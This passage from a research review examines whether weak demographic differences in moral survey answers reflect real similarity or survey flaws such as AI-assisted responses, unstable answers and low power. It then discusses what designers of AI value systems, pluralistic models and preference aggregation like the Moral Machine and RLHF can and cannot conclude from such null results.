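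How often survey participants use AI depends heavily on the platform. In a survey about drones, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI help in the written answers of fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each condition had only about 50 people, and the researchers inferred AI use from clues such as pasted text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a larger study that flagged 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from 12 other companies. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has shown that chatbots can complete surveys undetected, objects that outsiders can't test the tool.

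The two figures for Mechanical Turk differ partly because Xu and Malkin looked for people who ask a chatbot for help, while the Prolific study looked for software that completes a whole survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Reply to Westwood*. On either figure, a null result from Mechanical Turk needs more scrutiny than one from Prolific.

### When people disagree with themselves

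Attentive people also change their answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, participants went against their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs of patients, but at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent. Keswani and colleagues found that answers changed at rates of 6 to 20%, with more changes on harder cases.

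Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas are no more stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six of these dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In the footbridge case, 10% moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in the least stable case 20% did. The average correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66.

If each answer has the same chance *e* of flipping, a gap in percentages shrinks to (1 − 2*e*) of its size. A 10% chance of flipping turns 60% versus 50% into 58% versus 50%. 20% random clicking has the same effect, because a random click matches the person's real view half the time.

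On rating scales, random errors cancel out in a large group, so the gap in scale points stays the same. But the errors widen the spread of answers, which reduces the standardised difference:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. At 0.66, a true *d* of 0.20 would appear as 0.16. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also list published retest correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which range from 0.46 for fairness in one study to 0.82 for purity in another. At 0.46, a *d* of 0.20 would appear as 0.14. This kind of noise can make small differences look smaller, but it can't make a large one disappear.

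Unreliable measures can also leave a study without a clear answer. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested nine hypotheses about morality and politics in three countries and found no support for most of them, largely because of poor model fit or measurement error in the political scales. This result is not evidence that moral values and politics are mostly unrelated.

It is debatable whether changed answers are noise. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely explanation. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes aren't just random, because they were more common when people found a case difficult or weighed many features. But that pattern doesn't rule out randomness, since even a small random variation in judgment can change a person's answer when the two patients seem almost equally deserving.

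Forced choices may cause some of the instability. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish people who are torn from people who don't care. Someone asked whether a trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers may have strong reasons on both sides, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has none. If forced to choose, both may answer arbitrarily. A torn group and an indifferent group could then each split 50/50, and the survey would show no difference between them. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report indecision, which in their simulations considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

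If people change their answer to a repeated question by mistake, the true gap between groups is larger than the survey shows, but if they are torn, they may have no firmer opinion to measure. Researchers can ask some questions twice to see how often answers change, and asking people why they changed their answers would help distinguish mistakes from indecision.

### How to show that a gap is small

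Researchers can support a null result with an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, they choose a limit *L*, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out a gap of *L* or more in either direction. If *g* is the observed gap and *SE* its standard error, a large study passes at the 5% level when

$$\frac{g + L}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L - g}{SE} > 1.645$$

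This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*L* and *L*. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each of the two tests is one-sided, with a 5% chance of error.

Lakens points out that combining this test with the ordinary one gives four possible results. The examples in the table use a limit of 5 points.

| People in each group | Shares saying yes | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
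|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51% and 50% | −1.6 to 3.6 | No difference detected, and any difference is below the limit |
| 10,000 | 52% and 50% | 0.8 to 3.2 | The groups differ, but by less than the limit |
| 1,000 | 60% and 50% | 6.4 to 13.6 | The groups differ, and by more than the limit |
| 100 | 53% and 50% | −8.6 to 14.6 | Undetermined |

An ordinary significance test would give the first and last rows the same verdict, although only the first supports a claim of similarity.

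The 1-point gap between American men and women on whether gambling is wrong provides a real example that passes. The smaller of the two surveys that Evans and Corichi report had 3,605 respondents. With half of them in each group and 29% objecting to gambling, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the two test values are (1 + 5)/1.5 = 4.0 and (5 − 1)/1.5 = 2.7. Both exceed 1.645, so the data rule out a gap of 5 points. The 90% interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5. (Survey weights would widen it somewhat, but they would have to raise the variance about two and a half times to change the result.)

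The bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues is inconclusive if we set a fairly strict limit of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.18 scale points. Men rated the use of facts about defendants 0.05 points fairer than other respondents did, with a standard error of about 0.10. The second test value is (0.18 − 0.05)/0.10 = 1.3, which is too low to rule out a difference larger than the limit. The 90% interval, which runs from −0.12 to 0.22, also extends past it. So the survey didn't detect a gender difference, but it doesn't show that any difference is within the limit. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, it would. A researcher who picked the limit after seeing the data could therefore report either conclusion.

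Ruling out small differences requires large samples. By Lakens's calculations, a study needs 1,713 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a *d* of 0.1, even if the groups are identical. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a *d* of 0.1 is a difference of 5 percentage points. Ruling out a 2-point difference would require nearly 11,000 people in each group.

Choosing the limit is the hardest part. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a later tutorial, describes a range of approaches. When neither theory nor practice suggests a limit, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough people to detect. That may be sensible for planning research on a budget, but it is a poor way to decide whether groups share a moral view. With 100 people in each group, the limit would be a *d* of about 0.41, so on an evenly split question the groups could be 20 percentage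 points apart and still count as equivalent.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues chose a correlation of 0.1 as the smallest worth considering, because researchers conventionally call smaller ones negligible and because a meta-analysis had found that every average correlation between a moral concern and politics was at least 0.15. For two groups of equal size on an evenly split question, a correlation of 0.1 means a gap of about 10 percentage points. The gender gap in the Moral Machine is probably six points, which would count as negligible under that limit but not under a limit of 5 points. Adding more players wouldn't change either result.

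### When opposite differences cancel

Even a precise equivalence test can mislead if researchers first average over questions. For example, the oldest and youngest Americans are more than 20 points apart on both pornography and extreme wealth, but in opposite directions, so the age gap averaged over the two questions is only half a point. The larger the sample, the more likely this average is to pass an equivalence test with a limit of 2 points, even though the age groups disagree strongly about both behaviours.

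A total score is especially likely to hide political differences, because political views relate to different values in opposite directions. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a Turkish study in which people who opposed equality valued deference more, but valued reciprocity, fairness and property rights less. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. If liberals scored 0.3 points higher on each of their two concerns and conservatives 0.2 points higher on each of their three, a total score would show no political difference.

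Researchers can avoid this by reporting each question separately, or by averaging the sizes of the gaps and ignoring their direction. The second method has the opposite bias, because chance produces gaps even between identical groups. With 100 people in each group and evenly split questions, identical groups would be 5 or 6 points apart on average. To correct for this, researchers can average the squared gaps, subtract the average squared standard error, and take the square root:

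$$\text{typical true gap} \approx \sqrt{\overline{g^2} - \overline{SE^2}}$$

Suppose the squared gaps in such a survey average 100, so a typical observed gap is 10 points. The standard error is about 7 points, so sampling error contributes about 50 of that 100. The typical true gap is then √(100 − 50), or about 7 points.

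## Are the groups really alike, with most disagreement inside them?

Group differences may be weak because the groups are alike on average and most disagreement is between members of the same group. Surveys with representative samples support this for gender, education and income on most topics. The support is weaker for religion and country, and the answers from some countries hardly overlap on sexual morality.

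### Patterns that turn up in many cultures

Knobe, an experimental philosopher, uses surveys and experiments to study people's intuitions about philosophical questions. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he argues that these intuitions are generally similar across groups. He claims that when researchers find an odd pattern among Western adults and look for it elsewhere, they usually find it, even in young children, though he doesn't claim that all groups give identical answers.

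One of his examples is that adults are more likely to say someone caused a side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful, even when the person didn't care about it. Leslie and colleagues tested children aged three to five with a story about Andy, who brings home a frog. Andy knows the frog will make his friend Janine happy in one version and upset in the other, and he doesn't care either way. Most three-year-olds couldn't follow this, and said that Andy cared just after hearing that he didn't. Four-year-olds understood it, and they already tended to call upsetting Janine more intentional than making her happy.

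In another example, Cova and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people in 19 countries to imagine disagreeing with someone over whether something is beautiful. Participants could answer that only one of them is correct, that both are, or that it makes no sense to talk about correctness. The first answer, which philosophers tend to favour, was the least popular in every region, though the share of people who chose it varied.

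Knobe thinks these patterns may be innate, but he leaves room for other explanations. He suggests that culture has so little effect on them because parents hardly ever discuss such abstract questions with their children. Parents do talk to their children about morality and religion, so he accepts that culture may matter more there. If he is right, his best evidence comes from the topics on which groups are most likely to agree. His suggestion would also help explain why religious groups gave similar answers about runaway trains but very different ones about abortion.

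### A hundred studies that found differences

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They counter the 30 studies in his original article with a list of 100 that report differences by culture, gender, age, social class and other traits. Several found that Chinese and Western respondents answered trolley problems differently. Stich and Machery also stress that philosophers are unusual. Starmans and Friedman gave professors and laypeople a story about someone who has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Philosophers disagreed dramatically with both laypeople and other professors about whether this person has knowledge.

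The list proves that differences exist, which Knobe accepts, but it is poor evidence of how common or large they are. Stich and Machery included only studies that found a difference, and they gave no effect sizes. They also counted personality and thinking style as demographic traits. Their total of over 40 million participants consists almost entirely of the Moral Machine's decisions, counted as if each came from a different person. (They call the total misleading themselves, and give a figure of about 93,000 without the three largest studies.)

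One entry on the list is the study of 145 moral scenarios that found only tiny effects. Its title calls moral judgments "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion, so the study could also have gone on Knobe's own list.

The two sides also disagree about replication. Stich and Machery concede that several early reports of group differences failed to replicate, but point out that those reports came from just two papers. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies in Knobe's original article. But Knobe lists three later studies that replicated or extended the finding about children and side effects.

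### Is a shared direction enough?

Robbins and colleagues tested the side-effect pattern in several cultures, and it reversed in some of them. They suspected that people there were showing deference to the High Chief in the story. In a follow-up in Samoa and Vanuatu, they made him a commoner for half of the participants, who were far less inclined to say that he had helped intentionally. Knobe concludes that the cultures share the same basic criteria for intentional action. That is a reasonable conclusion about how people understand intention, but the original result is still a real difference in how cultures judge their leaders.

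In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Knobe says the two sides disagree about which comparisons are more important, not about how large a difference must be to matter. On beauty, for example, both sides agree that cultures differ little and that philosophers differ a lot from everyone else.

For moral judgments, though, whether groups count as alike depends largely on whether a shared direction is enough. Arutyunova and colleagues found that men and women in both Russia and Western countries judged harmful actions less permissible than harmful omissions, harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact less permissible than harm without it. Similarly, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports that more and less individualistic societies had similar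 views about which ordinary behaviours are inconsiderate or vulgar in which situations, even though their norms differed.

Such findings are good evidence that groups respond to the same considerations, but much weaker evidence that they reach the same verdicts, because groups may weigh those considerations differently.

### How much do groups overlap?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about men and women, with far more data. In 2005 Janet Hyde proposed the gender similarities hypothesis, which holds that men and women are alike on most, but not all, psychological traits. Eagly and Revelle (2022) report in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men* that 78% of the 128 gaps Hyde collected had a Cohen's *d* of 0.35 or less. A larger review by Zell and colleagues found an average of 0.21. But Archer's 2019 review, which also covered crime statistics,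 found an average of 0.43, so the answer depends partly on which traits a reviewer includes.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared groups on values, trust and moral attitudes. They used the World Values Survey, with 86,272 people in 60 countries, and calculated the share of answers that two groups have in common. If both groups' answers follow normal distributions with the same spread,

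$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A *d* of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92%, and even a *d* of 0.8, which is large by Cohen's conventions, gives 69%.

| Groups compared | Average overlap on 22 scales | Lowest overlap | Subject of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 97% | 90% | Valuing adventure and excitement |
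| Age groups | 96% | 65% | Valuing adventure and excitement |
| Education levels | 96% | 74% | Sexual and personal morality |
| Income groups | 96% | 79% | Left–right politics |
| Religious denominations | 91% | 66% | Domestic violence |
| Countries | 84% | 6% | Sexual and personal morality |

These samples were representative, so the similarities can't be an artefact of a website that attracts technology enthusiasts. For gender in particular, this is strong evidence that the groups really are alike.

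Some of the averages still make groups look more alike than they are. Those for age, education and income include comparisons between neighbouring groups, such as people born only a few years apart. The religious comparison covers seven denominations and leaves out people with no religion, who differed most from believers on abortion in the American surveys. Pooling 60 countries may also hide larger gender gaps in some of them. *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) found that men and women differed more in individualist and gender-equal societies.

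Overlap can also make groups seem more alike than they are. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100% minus the gap between the groups. Republicans and Democrats are 47 points apart on whether abortion is morally wrong, so their answers overlap by 53%, even though most Republicans call it wrong and most Democrats don't.

### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, studied three datasets covering up to 67 countries and found that countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share with each other. They also ruled out differences in response style and the tendency to compare oneself with people nearby as explanations for their results.

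The overlap study allows a rough estimate of how much variation lies between countries. Two countries differed by an average *d* of 0.39. If country averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, measured in units of the spread within a country, two random countries differ by about 1.13τ on average. That makes τ about 0.35, and the share of variance between countries is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2} = \frac{0.12}{1.12} \approx 11\%$$

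By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the variation is between people in the same country. For gender, an overlap of 97% means a *d* of about 0.08, so less than 0.2% of the variation is between men and women. These figures are averages over many scales, and the share between countries must be far higher for sexual morality.

*Burnout among psychotherapists* (2022) later found a pattern similar to Fischer and Schwartz's in 12 European countries, and concluded that people differ in values regardless of where they come from. The replication is modest because everyone in the sample had the same profession. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), however, reports that countries have been moving apart, while disagreement within countries has risen in some and fallen in others. If these trends continue, the share of variation that lies between countries will probably grow.

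### Grouping people by their answers

Demographic traits are poor proxies for moral outlook because people who share them can differ in almost everything else that shapes their views, including upbringing, friends and temperament. Some of these differences predict moral judgments. Knobe cites evidence that people who tend to question their first intuition are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Stich and Machery's list includes studies that link moral judgments to personality, working memory and sensitivity to disgust. These links may help explain why people in the same demographic group disagree, but they aren't evidence against Knobe's claim about cultures and ages.

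Researchers can start by looking for people who give similar answers, rather than starting with demographic groups. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) goes partway, using European Social Survey data to describe each culture by how often particular value priorities occur among its members. Averages can hide these differences within a culture. Two countries may have the same average even if everyone in one considers tradition moderately important, while the other is split between people who revere it and people who reject it.

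Most clustering methods will divide any dataset into groups, even when opinion varies smoothly. A cluster of like-minded people is more credible if it reappears in a new sample and its members still belong to it years later.

Long-term studies of values suggest that membership would be only moderately stable. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans who were about 21 on average in 1990. For three broad values, the correlations between consecutive surveys rose from 0.43–0.55 at the start to 0.64–0.72 at the end. Suppose researchers split people into two types at the median of one of these scores. If the scores are normally distributed and correlate at *r* between two surveys, the share of people who stay in the same type is

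$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

By this estimate, 67% of people would keep the same type when *r* is 0.5 and 75% would when it is 0.7, compared with 50% if people changed type at random. Most of those who switched would have started near the dividing line.

Demographics would probably only weakly predict who belongs to which type. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analysed 11 years of data from 10,860 people. Differences between people accounted for 45% to 59% of the variance in their values. The rest was variation within the same person over time, from real change or noise. A trait that doesn't change, such as year of birth, can explain only the differences between people. The individual-level predictors in the study's models explained a small proportion of the variance.

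### Small gaps that add up

The main objection to the case for similarity is that small group differences on each question can add up to a much larger difference across a whole set of answers. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B say yes to each of 20 questions. Members of A then say yes 12 times on average and members of B 10 times. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of these totals is about 2.2, so *d* is 2/2.2, or 0.9, for the total, compared with 0.2 for one question. Someone guessing a person's group would be right 55% of the time from a single answer and about 67% of the time from all 20.

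The increase is smaller if people who say yes to one question tend to say yes to the others. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of answers, the *d* for the total drops to about 0.5.

Gaps in opposite directions would cancel in a total score, so researchers instead calculate *D*, the distance between the groups' whole profiles. If the answers are uncorrelated, *D* is the square root of the sum of the squared *d* values.

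In Zakharin and Bates's American results, converted to *d*, women scored about 0.35 higher than men on care and 0.32 higher on equality. Men scored about 0.28 higher on proportionality and 0.26 higher on both loyalty and authority, and there was almost no gap on purity. The average gap across these six moral concerns is 0.25, an overlap of 90%. If the concerns are treated as uncorrelated, the six gaps together give a *D* of about 0.67, an overlap of 74%. They are in fact correlated, which could make the true distance larger or smaller.

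Personality research has found much larger distances. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* (Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing, 2012) combined 15 traits for 10,261 Americans and found a distance (*D*) of 2.71 between men and women. It reports an overlap of 10%, calculated by dividing the shared area by the combined area of both distributions. The overlap would be about 18% on Hanel and colleagues' measure. *D* fell to 1.71 without the trait that differed most.

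The result also depends on corrections for measurement error. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* gives a *D* of 1.49 from the same study. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter describes a 2025 study of five broad traits in 27 countries that found a *D* of 0.67.

A large *D* means that someone could often guess a person's group from all their answers together. The groups may still disagree only slightly on each question, so the gender similarities hypothesis can be correct even when *D* is large. Eagly and Revelle reach much the same conclusion about sex differences in general.

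Small effects can also accumulate over a lifetime. Zakharin and Bates found a correlation of only about 0.2 between age and a combined score for proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. But they estimate an expected difference of 0.78 standard deviations between 18-year-olds and 80-year-olds. The two groups' scores would then overlap by about 70%, much less than a correlation of 0.2 might suggest.

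### Small gaps that change a majority

A small gap can also decide which option wins. Suppose 53% of group A and 45% of group B support a proposal, which is a gap of 8 points and an overlap of 92%. If A makes up a share *w* of the people who answer, total support is

$$0.53\,w + 0.45\,(1-w)$$

With equal numbers from each group, support is 49% and the proposal loses. If 70% of respondents belong to A, support is 50.6% and it wins. The proposal wins whenever A's share is above 62.5%. An unbalanced sample can therefore produce the wrong majority even though the groups are very similar.

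This can happen only when opinion is almost evenly divided. It wouldn't affect the strong preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine experiment, but it could easily affect the closely divided choice between fairness and performance in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues.

Even in the example, most of the disagreement is within the groups. If the proposal wins, 47% of group A and 55% of group B are on the losing side, so a person's group is a weak predictor of whether they got what they wanted.

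### What would show that the similarity is real?

To tell whether groups are really alike or the survey is flawed, researchers could ask volunteers and a large random sample the same mix of unfamiliar and contested questions. They would use several versions of each question, some with an option to treat people equally, and repeat some questions later. Each explanation for a weak difference predicts different results from these comparisons.

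| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Real similarity | The gap stays small throughout, and people mostly repeat their own answers |
| Self-selection | The gap is wider in the random sample than among the volunteers |
| Unequal measurement | The gap changes once researchers correct for how each group understands the questions or uses the scale |
| Question framing | The gap widens with different answer options or more contested topics |
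| Low power or noisy answers | The gap turns out to be larger in the bigger sample, or after correction for changed answers |

Surveys need to ask each person the same question more than once, because careless answers can make people in the same group appear to disagree. Existing evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is real. On one controversial choice in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, two people picked at random would disagree about 47% of the time, while two answers from the same person would differ only about 21% of the time.

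Existing evidence fits the view that men and women really are alike on most moral topics, because the gap between them stays small across different kinds of sample. When surveys find little difference between political or religious groups, real similarity is a plausible explanation only for unfamiliar dilemmas and widely shared norms.

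## What may designers of AI values conclude from a weak group difference?

When a survey finds only a weak group difference, designers can conclude that a person's group is a poor guide to how they answered those questions. The finding doesn't show that people agree or establish whose answers should count.

Designers need evidence beyond a comparison of group averages to conclude that one average can represent everyone, that they no longer need demographic quotas, that the finished system won't harm any group, or that people agree.

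### Four tempting conclusions

If the group averages are close on the questions the system will face, which an equivalence test can show, a pooled average works as well as separate ones. But it may still poorly represent what people want. Suppose a survey asks how readily a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). If half of the men and half of the women choose 1 and everyone else chooses 7, both groups average 4, and a chatbot built to that average would follow a policy that nobody chose. To justify using the average, designers also need to know how widely the answers vary and whether people on both sides would accept a compromise.

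Quotas set how many people from each group take part in a survey. If the people who take part are typical of their group, the error from having the wrong mix of two groups is

$$\text{error in average} = (\text{group's share of sample} - \text{its share of population}) \times \text{gap}$$

If researchers have ruled out a gender gap of 5 points or more, using a sample with 73% men instead of 50% would shift the overall average by less than 1.2 points. Designers could reasonably drop the gender quota and spend the money on more questions. This applies only to topics like the one tested, since groups that agree about one topic may differ widely on another. Designers would also need an earlier study with enough people from each group to rule out the gap.

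A sample could also meet every demographic quota and still have too many people who are optimistic about AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave.

Null results can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose AI assistants learn their values and influence them in return. Assistants that stuck closely to a user's past values could stop people from adapting when conditions changed. The simulation depends on simple assumptions about how AI influences people, but it is a good reason to repeat surveys instead of setting a value target only once.

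Whether a system harms a group depends on what happens to the group's members, which an opinion survey doesn't measure. Suppose 80% of people in each of two groups say it is fair for a bail tool to count earlier arrests. If police arrest members of one group twice as often for the same conduct, judges who follow the tool will still keep more of that group in jail. Designers can detect this harm only by testing the system's effects on each group.

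Some people may object to such a pattern without any of their answers showing it. Flanigan and Si study wishes about a decision rule as a whole, such as the wish that its harms not fall disproportionately on protected groups. Someone asked which of two people a car should spare can't express this wish, because the right answer depends on whom the car spares in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can completely miss the strongest wishes of this kind.

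A weak group difference doesn't show that people agree. Suppose 60% of every age group, sex, religion and party say that a chatbot should give its opinion when asked, and 40% say that it shouldn't. Every group difference is zero, even though 40% of people disagree with the majority. A larger survey would only measure the zero difference more precisely. To claim agreement, designers need to show that a large majority within each group gives the same answer.

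The same example shows what a null result is good for. If the developer follows the majority, 60% of users get the behaviour they want. Building a separate version for each group would still satisfy only 60%, because every group has the same majority. If each user could choose, everyone could be satisfied. So a null result is a good argument against tailoring a chatbot to its users' demographics, but no argument against letting users adjust it themselves. (Individual choice doesn't work for a self-driving car, whose decisions also affect people outside it.)

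People could all agree on a moral question and still be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that judging an algorithm by how closely it matches Moral Machine answers uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting how a population would judge a case from deriving a judgment from moral principles. A model could do either one well and the other badly. Surveys help with prediction, but designers who want principles that are justified as well as popular also need moral argument.

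### What a null result means for each kind of pluralism

Designers who want to respect disagreement have to decide what the system should do about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model, and a weak group difference has different implications for each.

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. In the 60/40 example, the model should present both answers whether or not groups differ.

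Group data help a developer decide which views to include mainly when a view is rare overall but common in a small group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, 30% of its members hold some view, and nobody else does. Only 3% of the population then holds the view, so a developer who left out views held by fewer than 5% of people would miss it. If a precise comparison instead shows that the group answers like everyone else, the overall shares are enough to decide which views to include. The developer still has to choose the cut-off, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen window of views can create a false balance between weak positions and stronger ones.

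A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully answer from a given perspective, such as a philosophical school, a culture or a set of values. A weak group difference is a reason not to steer it by demographic traits. If men and women answer a question almost alike, telling a model to answer as a woman should barely change its reply, but language models given such personas tend to exaggerate group differences. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by broad attributes can stereotype people. Steering by users' own stated values avoids much of this problem.

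A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Asked the 60/40 question many times, it would say yes about 60% of the time. If two groups have the same distribution of answers, one target can serve both. On a rating scale, groups with similar averages can still have different distributions, so Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions. This approach suits a model that simulates public opinion, but it is less suitable for giving advice, because a user could ask the same question twice and receive opposite recommendations.

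Language models match people's moral judgments worst when people disagree most. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 51,776 judgments of 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had language models judge each dilemma as many times as people had. On average, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best GPT models differed by about 25 percentage points from the human share. When people were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 34 points, because the models often gave the same verdict each time, usually "acceptable".

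Russo and colleagues tried to fix this by telling a model to answer as people of different ages and genders, but the results were slightly worse than those of GPT models without personas. Giving the model sets of moral values worked much better, improving the match with human judgments by 64%. The researchers sampled these values according to how often forum members had used each one to explain their verdicts on similar topics. The values came from the same forum as the verdicts, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Still, one would expect this result if most moral disagreement is within demographic groups.

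*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, recommends separating two questions: how a model should respond to disagreement, and whether the judgments of a whole population, a country or a smaller group define success. A weak group difference helps with the second question because it suggests that the choice of group will matter little. It doesn't help designers decide how to treat the people who disagree.

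### How averaging can erase a minority

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a system that could choose between crash outcomes. They had 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million players, or about 14 per player. They described each outcome as a list of 23 features, *x*, such as how many girls it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For each player *i*, they estimated a list of weights, β, which shows how much that player cares about each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the player's score for an outcome. They then averaged the weights over all *N* players:

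$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i \qquad\qquad \text{score of an outcome} = \bar{\beta}\cdot x$$

The car would choose the outcome with the highest score only if it couldn't avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle the matter.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging by comparing the system's choices with the winners of simulated votes among the individual players' models. The choices matched 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes. This is high accuracy for reproducing a vote, but it doesn't measure how many people the outcome satisfies, because a match counts the same whether the vote splits 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

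Averaging preferences can hide dissent. Suppose 60 players give sparing the young a weight of +1 and 40 give it a weight of −1. The average is +0.2, so if everything else is equal, the car spares the young every time. It would do the same if all 100 players had a weight of +0.2. If the developer keeps only the average, nobody can tell these two populations apart.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what happens when people disagree about many features at once. In their model, a minority makes up a share α of the population, and everyone within the minority or the majority has the same preferences. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle φ between the two arrows measures how far apart the groups are. They disagree about a share φ/180° of random dilemmas. When the system averages the two arrows, the minority's share of the disputed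 dilemmas works out as

$$\text{share the minority wins} = \frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right)$$

For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

When everyone answers honestly, the minority's influence is close to its share of the population if the disagreement is mild, and almost vanishes if it is severe. If people misreport their preferences to shift the average, the results are either unstable or stable with the majority winning every dispute.

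This objection is weaker for demographic groups that barely differ. If men and women have almost the same average weights, the angle between those weights is small, and neither sex loses much from averaging. But the formula depends only on what people prefer, so it applies equally to a minority who share an opinion but come from every demographic group. Averaging can still leave these dissenters worse off when the group difference is weak. They are also harder to notice, because comparing how satisfied men and women are would show no difference.

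None of the alternatives is ideal. Feffer and colleagues show that taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Letting one randomly chosen person decide gives the minority wins in proportion to its size over many decisions, but leaves much to chance. Feffer and colleagues think developers may also need ways for people to discuss and reconcile their values. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the players with several models instead of one, which could preserve the main blocs of opinion.

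Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train a model on people's comparisons of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) points out that pooling everyone's comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule. Earlier researchers had proved that this rule is Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it and can give minority preferences too little weight.

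Freedman proposes making the vote explicit. A developer would estimate a separate set of preferences for each person, choose some of these simulated people as a jury, and have them vote on the model's possible replies. In a test with simulated jurors, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. This approach represents individuals, so it doesn't require demographic groups to differ, but someone still has to decide who is on the jury.

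### Should every group have a say anyway?

One possible conclusion is that designers should sample more heavily from groups with more measured internal disagreement. The standard argument for this comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. To estimate an overall average as precisely as possible with a fixed number of interviews, researchers should interview people from each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. This allocation depends on disagreement within the groups, not the gap between them. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 95% of one and 50% of the other say yes to a question. The standard deviations are about 0.22 and 0.50, so out of 1,000 interviews, about 300 should go to the first group and 700 to the second.

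This approach avoids paying for interviews that add little information. It also avoids treating a few people as spokespeople for a group whose members disagree with one another, and it avoids choosing arbitrarily which of countless possible groups deserve a quota. But it has an odd result in the extreme case where everyone in a group gives the same answer, because one interview is then enough and the rest of the group has no part in the process.

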